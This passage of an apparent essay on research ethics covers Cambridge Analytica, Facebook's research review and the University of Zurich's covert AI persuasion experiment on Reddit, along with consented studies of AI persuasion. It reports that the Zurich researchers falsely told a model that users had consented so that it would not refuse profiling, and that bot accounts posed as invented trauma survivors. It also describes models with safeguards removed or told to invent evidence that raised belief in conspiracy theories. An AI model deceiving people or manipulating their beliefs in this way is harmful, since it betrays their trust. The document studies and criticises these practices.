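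Kogan and a colleague set up a private company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL in June 2014. Before collecting anything for SCL, they renamed the app, deleted the references to Cambridge and academic use, and added terms allowing GSR to sell the data. That summer a survey firm recruited 200,000 to 300,000 people, which cost SCL about $800,000. The app also collected information about their friends, where the friends' privacy settings allowed it. GSR delivered data and personality scores for 11 states in late 2014, and more data covering all 50 states in early 2015, for which SCL paid £230,000. Facebook later said that up to 87 million people were affected, while Cambridge Analytica said it had received data on no more than 30 million.

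The ethics panel refused Kogan's application after the data existed. The University of Cambridge (2018) stated that it rejected his 2015 application to use the GSR data in his academic research. He was reapplying when Facebook told him to delete the data, and he withdrew the second application. The university also said it had found no evidence to contradict his assurance that none of his academic data went to GSR.

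Ethics review therefore helped keep the data out of published science, but it did not contribute to the commercial collection, which a political client had paid for a year earlier. Some of the data may still have reached the university. Kogan told the committee that GSR gave his Cambridge lab an anonymized copy for research, though he did not say when.

This is the only one of the three cases in which a board stopped an academic project, so it supports the second premise, but the dates rule out the third premise. Stillwell's refusal comes closest to displacement, because SCL turned to newly collected commercial data after it failed to get an academic dataset. But Stillwell was keeping a promise to his participants, and selling their data to SCL would have put more knowledge in private hands.

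It is also unclear how much anyone learned about influence. GSR sold predictions of personality and did not test whether messages based on them changed anyone's mind. Kogan said that the predictions were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%, and that assuming everyone was average would have been more accurate. He had reason to play down their accuracy, because he was accused of helping to manipulate voters. But if his assessment is even roughly right, the company acquired a great deal of personal data and little scientific knowledge. We cannot infer from this case how ethics boards usually treat data that a company has already gathered, since another panel might have approved an anonymized version.

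### What Facebook changed

Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2018) that Facebook had at first emailed him datasets with no signed agreement, and had begun to formalize its academic collaborations only after the scandal over its emotion study.

Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, announced the new system that October in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014). He wrote that the company should have considered ways of answering the question without an experiment, had more senior people examine the plan, and explained itself better. Research on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or on deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would now get an enhanced review before it began, as would any collaboration with academics. The company would also teach new engineers about research practices during their training and collect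 its published papers on a website.

The rule on collaborations matters for displacement because it gave Facebook's researchers an extra hurdle if they worked with a professor, which they could avoid by working without one. The company had good reasons for the rule, given what had just happened, but it made the most publishable kind of research a little harder to start. This hurdle came from the company's response to bad publicity, not from a university's ethics board.

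Outsiders could not tell how good the new review was. A commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) said that judging it would require knowing who sat on the panel and when they would excuse researchers from asking for consent. It also warned against assuming that more review is always better, since ethics boards can be too strict as well as too lenient. Henry objected that users still would not give informed consent and that nobody independent would look at the plans.

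Facebook later gave more detail in *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), which explained that every proposal went first to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product tests, such as a change to the size or color of a button, and sent sensitive proposals to a group of five with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. Sensitive research could start only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that they had dealt with the possible harms. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*, all five were employees, and Molly Jackman said that much of Facebook's research was of a kind that university boards generally exempt.

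In one respect this was stricter than the federal system, where a majority vote is enough. But a federal board must have a member with no other tie to the institution, and Facebook's group had none. *If You're a Facebook User, You're Also a Research Subject* (2018), a Bloomberg article published in Fortune, reported that the group included policy and public relations staff. People in those jobs have reason to ask whether a study will embarrass the company, which is a different question from whether it will harm participants. Jackman did not say how many proposals the group refused or changed.

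### Publication after 2014

Others besides Yarkoni and Meyer warned that Facebook might publish less. In Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, research ethics expert Meslin said that attacking the company "could drive research underground." The sociologist Matthew Salganik later wrote in *Emotional Contagion*, part of his digital research textbook Bit by Bit, that the criticism "may have" pushed this kind of research out of public view. His source was Meyer's 2014 warning, so the textbook adds no new evidence that the prediction came true.

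Facebook had published large experiments before the uproar. *All the world's a laboratory*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, describes a 2012 paper for which Facebook's researchers randomly blocked some status updates from a pool of about 250 million users to see how information spreads. In another experiment, with 61 million users, Facebook tried to get people to vote in the 2010 congressional elections.

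Fortune reported that by June 2018, Facebook's public database listed more than 470 papers. Over 180 were about artificial intelligence, and only one, the 2010 voting experiment, was about elections. So Facebook had apparently published no election studies in the four years after the uproar, although it may have had several reasons for avoiding the subject. The database was also missing a 2015 paper that two Facebook employees had written with Kogan, an omission the company called an oversight.

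Facebook kept the right to veto or edit papers based on its data. None of the professors Bloomberg interviewed knew of a paper it had blocked. But Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist by then at MIT, said that researchers without a guaranteed right to publish tend to avoid potentially critical work. A social scientist who had worked at the company said that only "immensely positive, happy stories" came out. If they are right, a count of vetoed papers would miss most of Facebook's influence on research, because researchers would not propose studies the company might want to stop.

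Platforms and academics have since published some experiments on influence, including on politically sensitive subjects. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) lists several that they ran together, including tests of ways to reduce offensive content on Twitter and tests of moderation tools on Reddit. The most prominent were at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Around the 2020 US election, independent scholars and the company tested how the ranking of posts, resharing and exposure to like-minded sources affected users' political attitudes. The paper still describes academic access of this kind as rare compared with the experiments that platforms routinely run for themselves.

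*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that the share with ties to technology companies rose from 2020. But only 8% had an author employed by industry, and a tie could be an earlier grant or collaboration, so the rise does not mean that companies were publishing more of their own experiments.

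This evidence does not compare Facebook's research before and after the uproar. To show that the uproar led Facebook to do research without publishing it, one would need to know how many experiments on influence the company ran each year and what share it published. A list of papers can at best show how many were published, and Facebook's product tests rarely became papers even before 2014.

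## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the best-known covert experiment on AI persuasion, researchers posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum from November 2024 to March 2025, often in the voice of invented people. They counted how often the arguments changed someone's mind. Unlike Facebook's emotion study, which no ethics board assessed before it ran, this experiment was assessed by a committee at the University of Zurich. The researchers went ahead against much of the committee's advice.

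### The forum and its deltas

Reddit is made up of many separate forums, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators set their own rules. On r/ChangeMyView, which has about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of that opinion. When a comment leads the original poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta," after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics.

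Researchers like deltas because people award them publicly and without payment, so a study doesn't have to rely on volunteers' questionnaire answers. But deltas are a rough measure, because a poster may give one for a minor concession and nobody checks whether the new opinion lasts. Posters have also asked to hear the other side, which makes them an odd group for studying how propaganda affects people who haven't.

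### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*. They had registered the study publicly beforehand. Their software handled each new post in six steps:

1. A language model filtered out posts that called for knowledge of anything after December 2023, which the models might lack.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability.
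3. In the personalized condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model judged the candidates against each other in a knockout tournament.
6. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalized condition, they also received the guesses about the poster. Both conditions used a mix of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For the third condition, "community aligned," the team trained a version of GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies would match the forum's style.

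In the instructions for guessing people's traits, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," so it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Presumably they wanted to keep the model from refusing the task.

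A researcher read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful or unethical. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments that passed, including one by a supposed male survivor of statutory rape, one written "as a Black man" that criticized Black Lives Matter, and one by someone who claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Evidently the team did not count a false life story as harmful. The researchers later said that no comment had advocated a harmful position, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

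### The draft result and its weaknesses

The team had replied to 1,061 posts when it wrote the draft. It dropped those that had since disappeared from the forum and analyzed the other 478. Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%. Human comments earned one just under 3% of the time, so the researchers reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

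Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the design, but the experiment could not show whether it helped. Personalized replies did only one point better than generic ones, and if the three conditions had about 160 posts each, the margin of error on that difference is roughly eight points.

The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomized posts among the three AI conditions and had no matching human group. The human rate is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote a single line. The researchers tried to address this by comparing the AI with individual users who had made at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalized replies did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of the "experts" among them, who had also earned 30 deltas before that year began. The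 researchers reported that the result also held after they accounted for how quickly the AI replies appeared.

The missing posts made up 55% of the total. If people who delete their posts are also less likely to award deltas, dropping those posts raises the success rate, and the researchers did not explain whether they had treated the human comments in the same way. Some of the posters may have been bots themselves. The AI accounts could also claim whatever experience suited the argument, which an honest person cannot do. When a poster gave a delta to an invented surrogate mother or abuse survivor, the lie may have persuaded them as much as the reasoning did.

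The draft also claims that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and the researchers inferred from this that networks of bots could blend into online communities. But Logan MacGregor, a user who later became a moderator, told Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot and suspected a foreign government was behind it, though he had not reported it. Reddit's own systems did much better than its users, hiding the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts within two weeks.

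### Reconciling the counts

Reports of the experiment give different comment totals, mostly because they count different things. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, a Washington Post article (Ho, 2025), gives the moderators' figure of about 1,700. The Decoder reported 1,783. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an archive of 1,532 comments that the moderators later released with Reddit's authorization.

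| Count | Reported by | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 34 accounts | Ho | Every account the team tried to launch |
| 13 accounts | Ho | Those left after Reddit hid the posts of 21 |
| 33 accounts | Jaidka and Ahmed | Accounts with comments in the released archive |
| 1,061 posts | *Can AI Change Your View?* | Posts the team had answered by the time of the draft, with the experiment still running |
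| 478 posts | *Can AI Change Your View?* | The same posts, minus deletions |
| 1,783 comments, 137 deltas | The Decoder | Probably the whole experiment, including replies to deleted posts |
| 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads | Jaidka and Ahmed | The released archive, which spans five subreddits |

The researchers told users that the 13 surviving accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, compared with 7,000 on the whole forum. The 10 to 15 must be the total for all 13 accounts, since that rate over four months comes to between 1,200 and 1,800 posts.

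The Decoder's totals imply that 7.7% of comments won a delta. This is about half the average across the draft's three conditions, but nearly three times the human rate. The draft left out replies to deleted posts, which may explain much of the difference between the two figures. The researchers never published the full data that would settle how persuasive the accounts were.

### What the comments contained

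Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the rhetoric in each comment, and people checked samples of the labels. They found a first-person claim to an identity, such as lawyer, immigrant or survivor, in 43% of comments. These claims were false, since a language model has no job and no past. About 65% of comments appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research, while only 4% claimed formal credentials.

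Forty-six percent of the comments mentioned the identity of the person addressed or of a group, a category that overlaps with the first. This category is much broader than comments that exploited someone's profile, and the examples given include passing references to "teenagers" and "American tourists."

The analysis also found that 93% of comments disagreed with or corrected the poster. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with human arguments on the forum, where agreement and disagreement are about equally common. But almost all of the accounts' comments were direct replies, which the forum's rules require to disagree with the poster, so the rules may explain much of the difference.

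Finally, they looked for cues that encourage mental shortcuts. The most common was a vivid example used in place of evidence about how often something happens, which appeared in 44% of comments. They describe confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, as "especially prevalent," but they identified it in 24% of comments, less often than four other cues.

The archive doesn't show which condition produced each comment, and the human comparison comes from earlier studies of the forum, not the same threads. Jaidka and Ahmed also didn't test whether comments with invented identities won more deltas. Their work is good evidence that false biographies were routine rather than a few lapses, which the original team's draft had not mentioned. Jaidka and Ahmed considered their study exempt from ethics review because machines had written the comments and the data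 contained no personal information.

### What the ethics committee approved

The researchers told the moderators that the university's "Institutional Review Board" had approved the study, and gave an approval number. The university's account, reported in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), is more complicated. In April 2024, the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussion. Only one of the project's four parts involved chatbots on online forums, and the committee called that part "exceptionally challenging." It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

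The team did not disclose the experiment until it had collected its data, and it knowingly broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The ethics committee could only advise, so it could not stop the team.

The experiment also changed after the review. According to the moderators' public notice (CMV Mod Team, 2025, in *META*), the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had pointed to a provision that allows a group of studies to be reviewed before all the details are fixed. So the committee gave its opinion on a plan that did not include the profiling, and the number the team later cited was for that plan.

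A better-informed committee might still have missed the worst of it. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst sets conditions for waiving consent that are much like the American ones, and adds that participants should be able to withdraw their data afterwards. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that she might not have foreseen it. The committee couldn't have read the study's 1,700 comments in advance, as it could a questionnaire, because they hadn't been written yet. Any experiment in which a language model writes the material has this difficulty.

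It is unclear whose experiment it was. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university told the Swiss broadcaster's news site that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. That is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning to the principal investigator, unless the lead researcher was someone else. Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling, said she did not know whether the university or individuals had conducted the research. If the university is right, the team worked outside the institution while citing its approval.

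### From private complaint to withdrawal

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, to disclose the experiment, as they had planned from the start. MacGregor found them "extremely forthcoming" after that. They supplied the account names, the draft and the ethics documents.

The moderators complained to the university, asking it to oppose publication, apologize publicly, review how the study had been approved, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with users. The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would be stricter in future. But the committee had no power to forbid publication. The university believed that the project had yielded important insights and that its risks, such as trauma, were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

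The moderators told the forum about the experiment on April 26. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands without specifying them. By April 29 the university had told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers also apologized to the forum and permanently stopped using the data.

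The researchers dropped the paper after three days of publicity, whereas almost six weeks of private correspondence had led only to a warning. The university said they made the decision "of their own accord." It is impossible to tell which pressure counted most, because public anger and Reddit's legal threat arrived together. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) also reported that one of the researchers wrote to a Zurich colleague, Giovanni Spitale, that the team was getting dozens of death threats.

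The finding remained public after the researchers dropped the paper. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, and the press had already spread the claim that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people. The claim did not go through the peer review that might have corrected it.

### The researchers' defense

The team argued that earlier experiments had used artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being observed. The researchers said that asking for consent would have spoiled the study, because the targets of a propagandist who uses AI don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them. They added that they had the committee's approval, checked every comment and accounted for a negligible share of the forum's traffic.

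The point about consent is serious, and some of the replies miss it. The moderators objected that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone, but such a test can't show how an unsuspecting poster responds. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, made the stronger objection in The Atlantic's article that laboratory experiments had already found that AI can be more persuasive than most people. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study approved by an Oxford ethics committee, reached the conclusion in its title with participants who had all given informed consent. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so researchers can conceal quite a lot from people who have agreed to take part.

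Researchers therefore don't need covert studies to find out whether AI can beat human persuaders, though they may need them to learn how much more guarded people become when they know they are in a study. The Zurich team did not measure that effect, since it had no comparison group of informed users. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious," and that bad science is bad ethics. The draft's weaknesses partly support his criticism, because the case for waiving consent depends on what researchers can learn from the study.

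Other critics thought the deception went too far. Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, thought it was much worse than Facebook's emotion study and that the Reddit users' anger was more personal. Facebook had rearranged real posts by people's friends, whereas the Zurich accounts posted to strangers about a rape that never happened.

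### Harm to a community

Ethics reviewers mostly consider what a study might do to each person in it. The Zurich team seems to have thought the same way. MacGregor said the team's efforts to prevent harm amounted to arguing that comments like these appear online all the time and were unlikely to traumatize anyone. He accepted that the researchers meant well but thought they had hardly considered the forum as a whole.

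A forum for changing minds works only if its members believe that the people they argue with are real and mean what they say. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Losing that trust could harm the forum even if reading the comments left no single user worse off. This risk also explains why the moderators cared so much about publication. MacGregor feared that a paper in a prominent journal would turn the forum into "just another sandbox for researchers."

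The team answered that it added only 10 to 15 comments a day. This addresses the amount of AI text on the forum but not trust. Members who know that some of the personal stories were fake have reason to doubt the others.

Hurst compares moderators to school administrators, whose permission researchers seek before approaching pupils. Moderators' permission would add to individual consent, or partly make up for its absence where a committee waives it. The ChangeMyView moderators are open to research. They keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in and offer data to people who ask first. But they would have refused the Zurich experiment, and giving moderators a veto would prevent most covert experiments on forums, including any that a badly run forum might need.

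Fiesler treated the anger on the forum as evidence of harm, but some of that harm came from members finding out about the experiment. If the researchers had run the same accounts and told nobody, the members would not have felt betrayed, although the wrong would have been greater. Judging an experiment by the anger it causes is therefore hardest on researchers who disclose what they did.

### What has changed since

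The University of Zurich said its committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. Neither measure would make the committee's advice binding. MacGregor thought the real failure was that the advice was not binding, because somebody should have been able to tell the researchers no. Reddit told Research Live that it had refined its tools for detecting fake accounts, which would make a similar study harder to run whatever an ethics committee decided.

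Changes at other universities are harder to find. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research urged ethics boards, journal editors and peer reviewers to be extra vigilant, but this was not binding. Covert academic experiments on Reddit have continued to appear. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes automated accounts, some posing as human, that gave awards to Reddit users who had not consented. The researchers planned to debrief people through a single public post when the study came out. The deception was far milder than in the Zurich experiment, and the study seems to predate Reddit's recent removal of the function it used, so it can't show how ethics boards have behaved since the scandal.

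The Zurich researchers ran their experiment without a company's help, and their ethics reviewers had doubts but no power to stop it. This fits the idea that binding review keeps such studies rare elsewhere, although one case can't establish it. The research didn't move into a company as a result. The researchers completed the experiment but didn't publish it, because of the kind of pressure people usually cite to explain why companies keep their experiments quiet.

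The Coalition believes that companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than scientists have, but it offers no evidence of how many. It has stronger grounds to fear that scandals like this one give companies an excuse to restrict independent research, as some did after the Facebook study and Cambridge Analytica. Other academics could then lose access because the Zurich team disclosed its experiment, while a company that ran the same test on its own users would have had no ethics committee expecting it to tell those users.

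## Experiments with consenting participants

Much of the public evidence on how well AI persuades comes from people who agreed to take part in a study. In a typical survey experiment, researchers recruit paid participants through a website. Each participant reads a consent form, rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talks with a chatbot for a few minutes and rates the statement again. The researchers decide at random who gets a chatbot that argues for one side, then compare the groups. Companies use this method too, as Google DeepMind did in its study of manipulation.

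David Rand and his team recruited more than 2,300 Americans in late summer 2024 for a study published in *Nature*. Participants chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot that backed Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who got the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him, while chatbots had little effect on people who already agreed with them.

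### Training a model to persuade

The largest project of this kind also tested how much more persuasive a model becomes when trained to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

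The researchers tried two kinds of training on Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download and modify. In the simpler kind, they trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. This added 0.3 points to its effect on people's opinions, a gain small enough to be chance. For the other, they used 56,283 conversations to build a "reward model," which predicts how far a reply will move the person reading it. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points. The reward model raised the effect of the smallest Llama model they trained from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, gained only 0.6 points on average.

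Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. It also made the models less accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o followed this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model told to fabricate evidence was no more persuasive.

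The experiments also gave a fairly precise estimate of how much personalization adds to persuasion, a question the Zurich team could not settle by secretly profiling Reddit users. When participants supplied their own views and personal details, personalized arguments did 0.43 points better than generic ones (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Volunteered details may be less revealing than someone's posting history, so the comparison isn't exact. But the sample was large enough to detect a very small effect, and everyone in it had consented.

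The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, but outsiders could not find out what the company had done. This gap in the findings has nothing to do with ethics review.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

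A year later, several of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes.

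The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary volunteers. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI had been writing almost 300 words per reply in under a second, and the gap closed only when the researchers made it write about 55 words and take a minute and a half.

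Another experiment measured behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. For those who had discussed politics, typically ten months earlier, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. A company might have little commercial reason to pay for a follow-up like this, but such follow-ups are very important for judging the danger to elections.

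The researchers planned to recruit as many people as the volunteer pool, timetable and budget allowed, so ethics review did not set the study's size. The fundraisers alone cost £140 an hour each.

Academics can also compare rival companies' models without asking the companies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

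### A government institute with its own reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, took part in both British projects. Its own Research Assurance Board approved both, as did an Oxford ethics committee, and MIT's ethics board also approved the 2025 experiments. So we can't tell from these studies how strict the institute's board would be if it were the only check.

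An internal board's weakness is that its members work for the organization whose research they review, as Facebook's group of five employees did. The institute has no product to protect, but it belongs to a government, and people may reasonably want someone outside government to review research on changing citizens' political opinions. In these two projects, the university committees provided that outside review.

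The institute complicates the claim that ethics rules push this research into companies, because researchers can work there instead. Several researchers, including Kobi Hackenburg, lead author on both papers, hold positions at both Oxford and the institute. They benefit from public funding and continue to publish.

The researchers released enough data and code for others to reproduce their results, but the institute's policy forbids sharing transcripts with outsiders, so all but 24 of the conversations with debaters and fundraisers remain private. One reason is that transcripts often contain personal data. The other is that someone could train a persuasive model on transcripts marked with how much each person was persuaded, much as the institute's own researchers did to build their reward model. An American ethics board is not supposed to consider this kind of long-range misuse when it reviews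 a study. The institute does consider it when deciding what to release, so some knowledge about persuasion stays inside a public body.

### Promoting false beliefs and correcting them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. One might expect ethics boards to be especially wary of experiments designed to make people believe something false.

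In the first study, the team removed almost all the safeguards from GPT-4o. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective as the modified one in both directions. When the team told it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised belief by only 4.6.

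In the last study, the team told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

MIT's ethics board classed all four studies as exempt. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that some information might not be accurate. The warning was mild, since in most of the studies the team had allowed the chatbot to make things up. If American boards routinely blocked research on harmful influence, they would probably have blocked this project, so the decision counts against the second premise of the displacement claim.

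In the debriefing, everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory read a notice that it might have used false information, then talked with a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction. In the first study, the correction lowered average belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. The researchers measured belief immediately after the correction, so the false beliefs may return later.

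Ethical concerns did limit what Costello and colleagues could learn. To avoid causing participants to spread conspiracy theories online, the researchers asked them to write imaginary posts and say how likely they would be to share them. Chatbots that argued against a theory changed these answers much more than chatbots that promoted one. A platform could have observed what people actually posted, but only by letting the falsehoods spread.

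Related work tests whether people resist a chatbot once they know it is meant to change their minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied chatbot conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When they told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9 points, compared with about 11 without the warning. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with the warning reducing the effect by up to six points.

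This weakens the Zurich team's argument that asking for consent would have spoiled its experiment, but doesn't refute it, because even the people who got no warning knew they were in a study.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most of these studies rely on a single conversation that the researchers arranged. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that comes closer to daily use. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot built for the study, which argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

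Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the equivalent shifts were 1 percentage point for the hidden argument and 21 for the open conversation.

The study's handling of consent is less clear than its results. Its participants used a chatbot that the researchers had assigned to them, so their position was very different from that of Reddit users who did not know an experiment was under way. But the persuasion would have been hard to keep stealthy if a consent form had described it in full. The study's abstract does not include the wording of the consent form or describe a debriefing, so it does not establish whether participants agreed beforehand to some deception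 or learned about it afterwards.

Under American rules, eight weeks is probably too long for the exemption for benign interventions, but an ethics board could have approved a consent form that didn't mention the persuasion if it judged the risk minimal.

### Field experiments without a platform's permission

Researchers can also study influence on a commercial platform by paying people to change how they use it. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. They asked some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Columbia University's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers chose not to work with any platform, to stay independent.

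Recommendations alone had only a modest effect on what people watched, so some participants could also earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the nonpolitical content of the creators' videos. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Their policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the views of people who had followed nonpolitical creators, partly because the nonpolitical group moved to the right. The payments also increased donations to liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points compared with the control groups.

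The experiment didn't involve AI, but researchers could study chatbots the same way, by paying volunteers to use a particular one. The main drawback is that payment changes behavior. Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, because people who choose a creator for themselves probably trust that person more. But people who aren't expecting a paid quiz would probably watch fewer of the videos, and watch them less closely.

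Researchers can also build a realistic setting of their own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had volunteers choose an e-book from a real catalog, some with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. The conditions ranged from open advertising to hidden persuasion. The researchers recorded whether people chose a sponsored book, whether they would trade it for a dollar, and whether they noticed the promotion. A bookseller probably wouldn't publish a test of whether customers notice its chatbot steering them.

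*Open Platform Field Experiments* compares several other designs. Volunteers can install a browser extension that reorders or labels the posts they see, without any change to the platform. But the extension may stop working when the company updates its site, and people willing to install one may not be typical users. Bluesky, a social network with an open technical design, lets outsiders build their own feeds and moderation tools, so researchers can change what people see without a company's approval, and users can knowingly opt in.

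With chatbots, researchers can pay for access to a commercial model and put it in their own interface. They don't need the company's permission for each study, but the company still controls the model. While Costello and colleagues were collecting data, Google replaced the Gemini version under test with a newer one.

### How many people an experiment needs

The smaller an effect is, the more people a study needs to detect it. Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of *d* standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

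n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many people.

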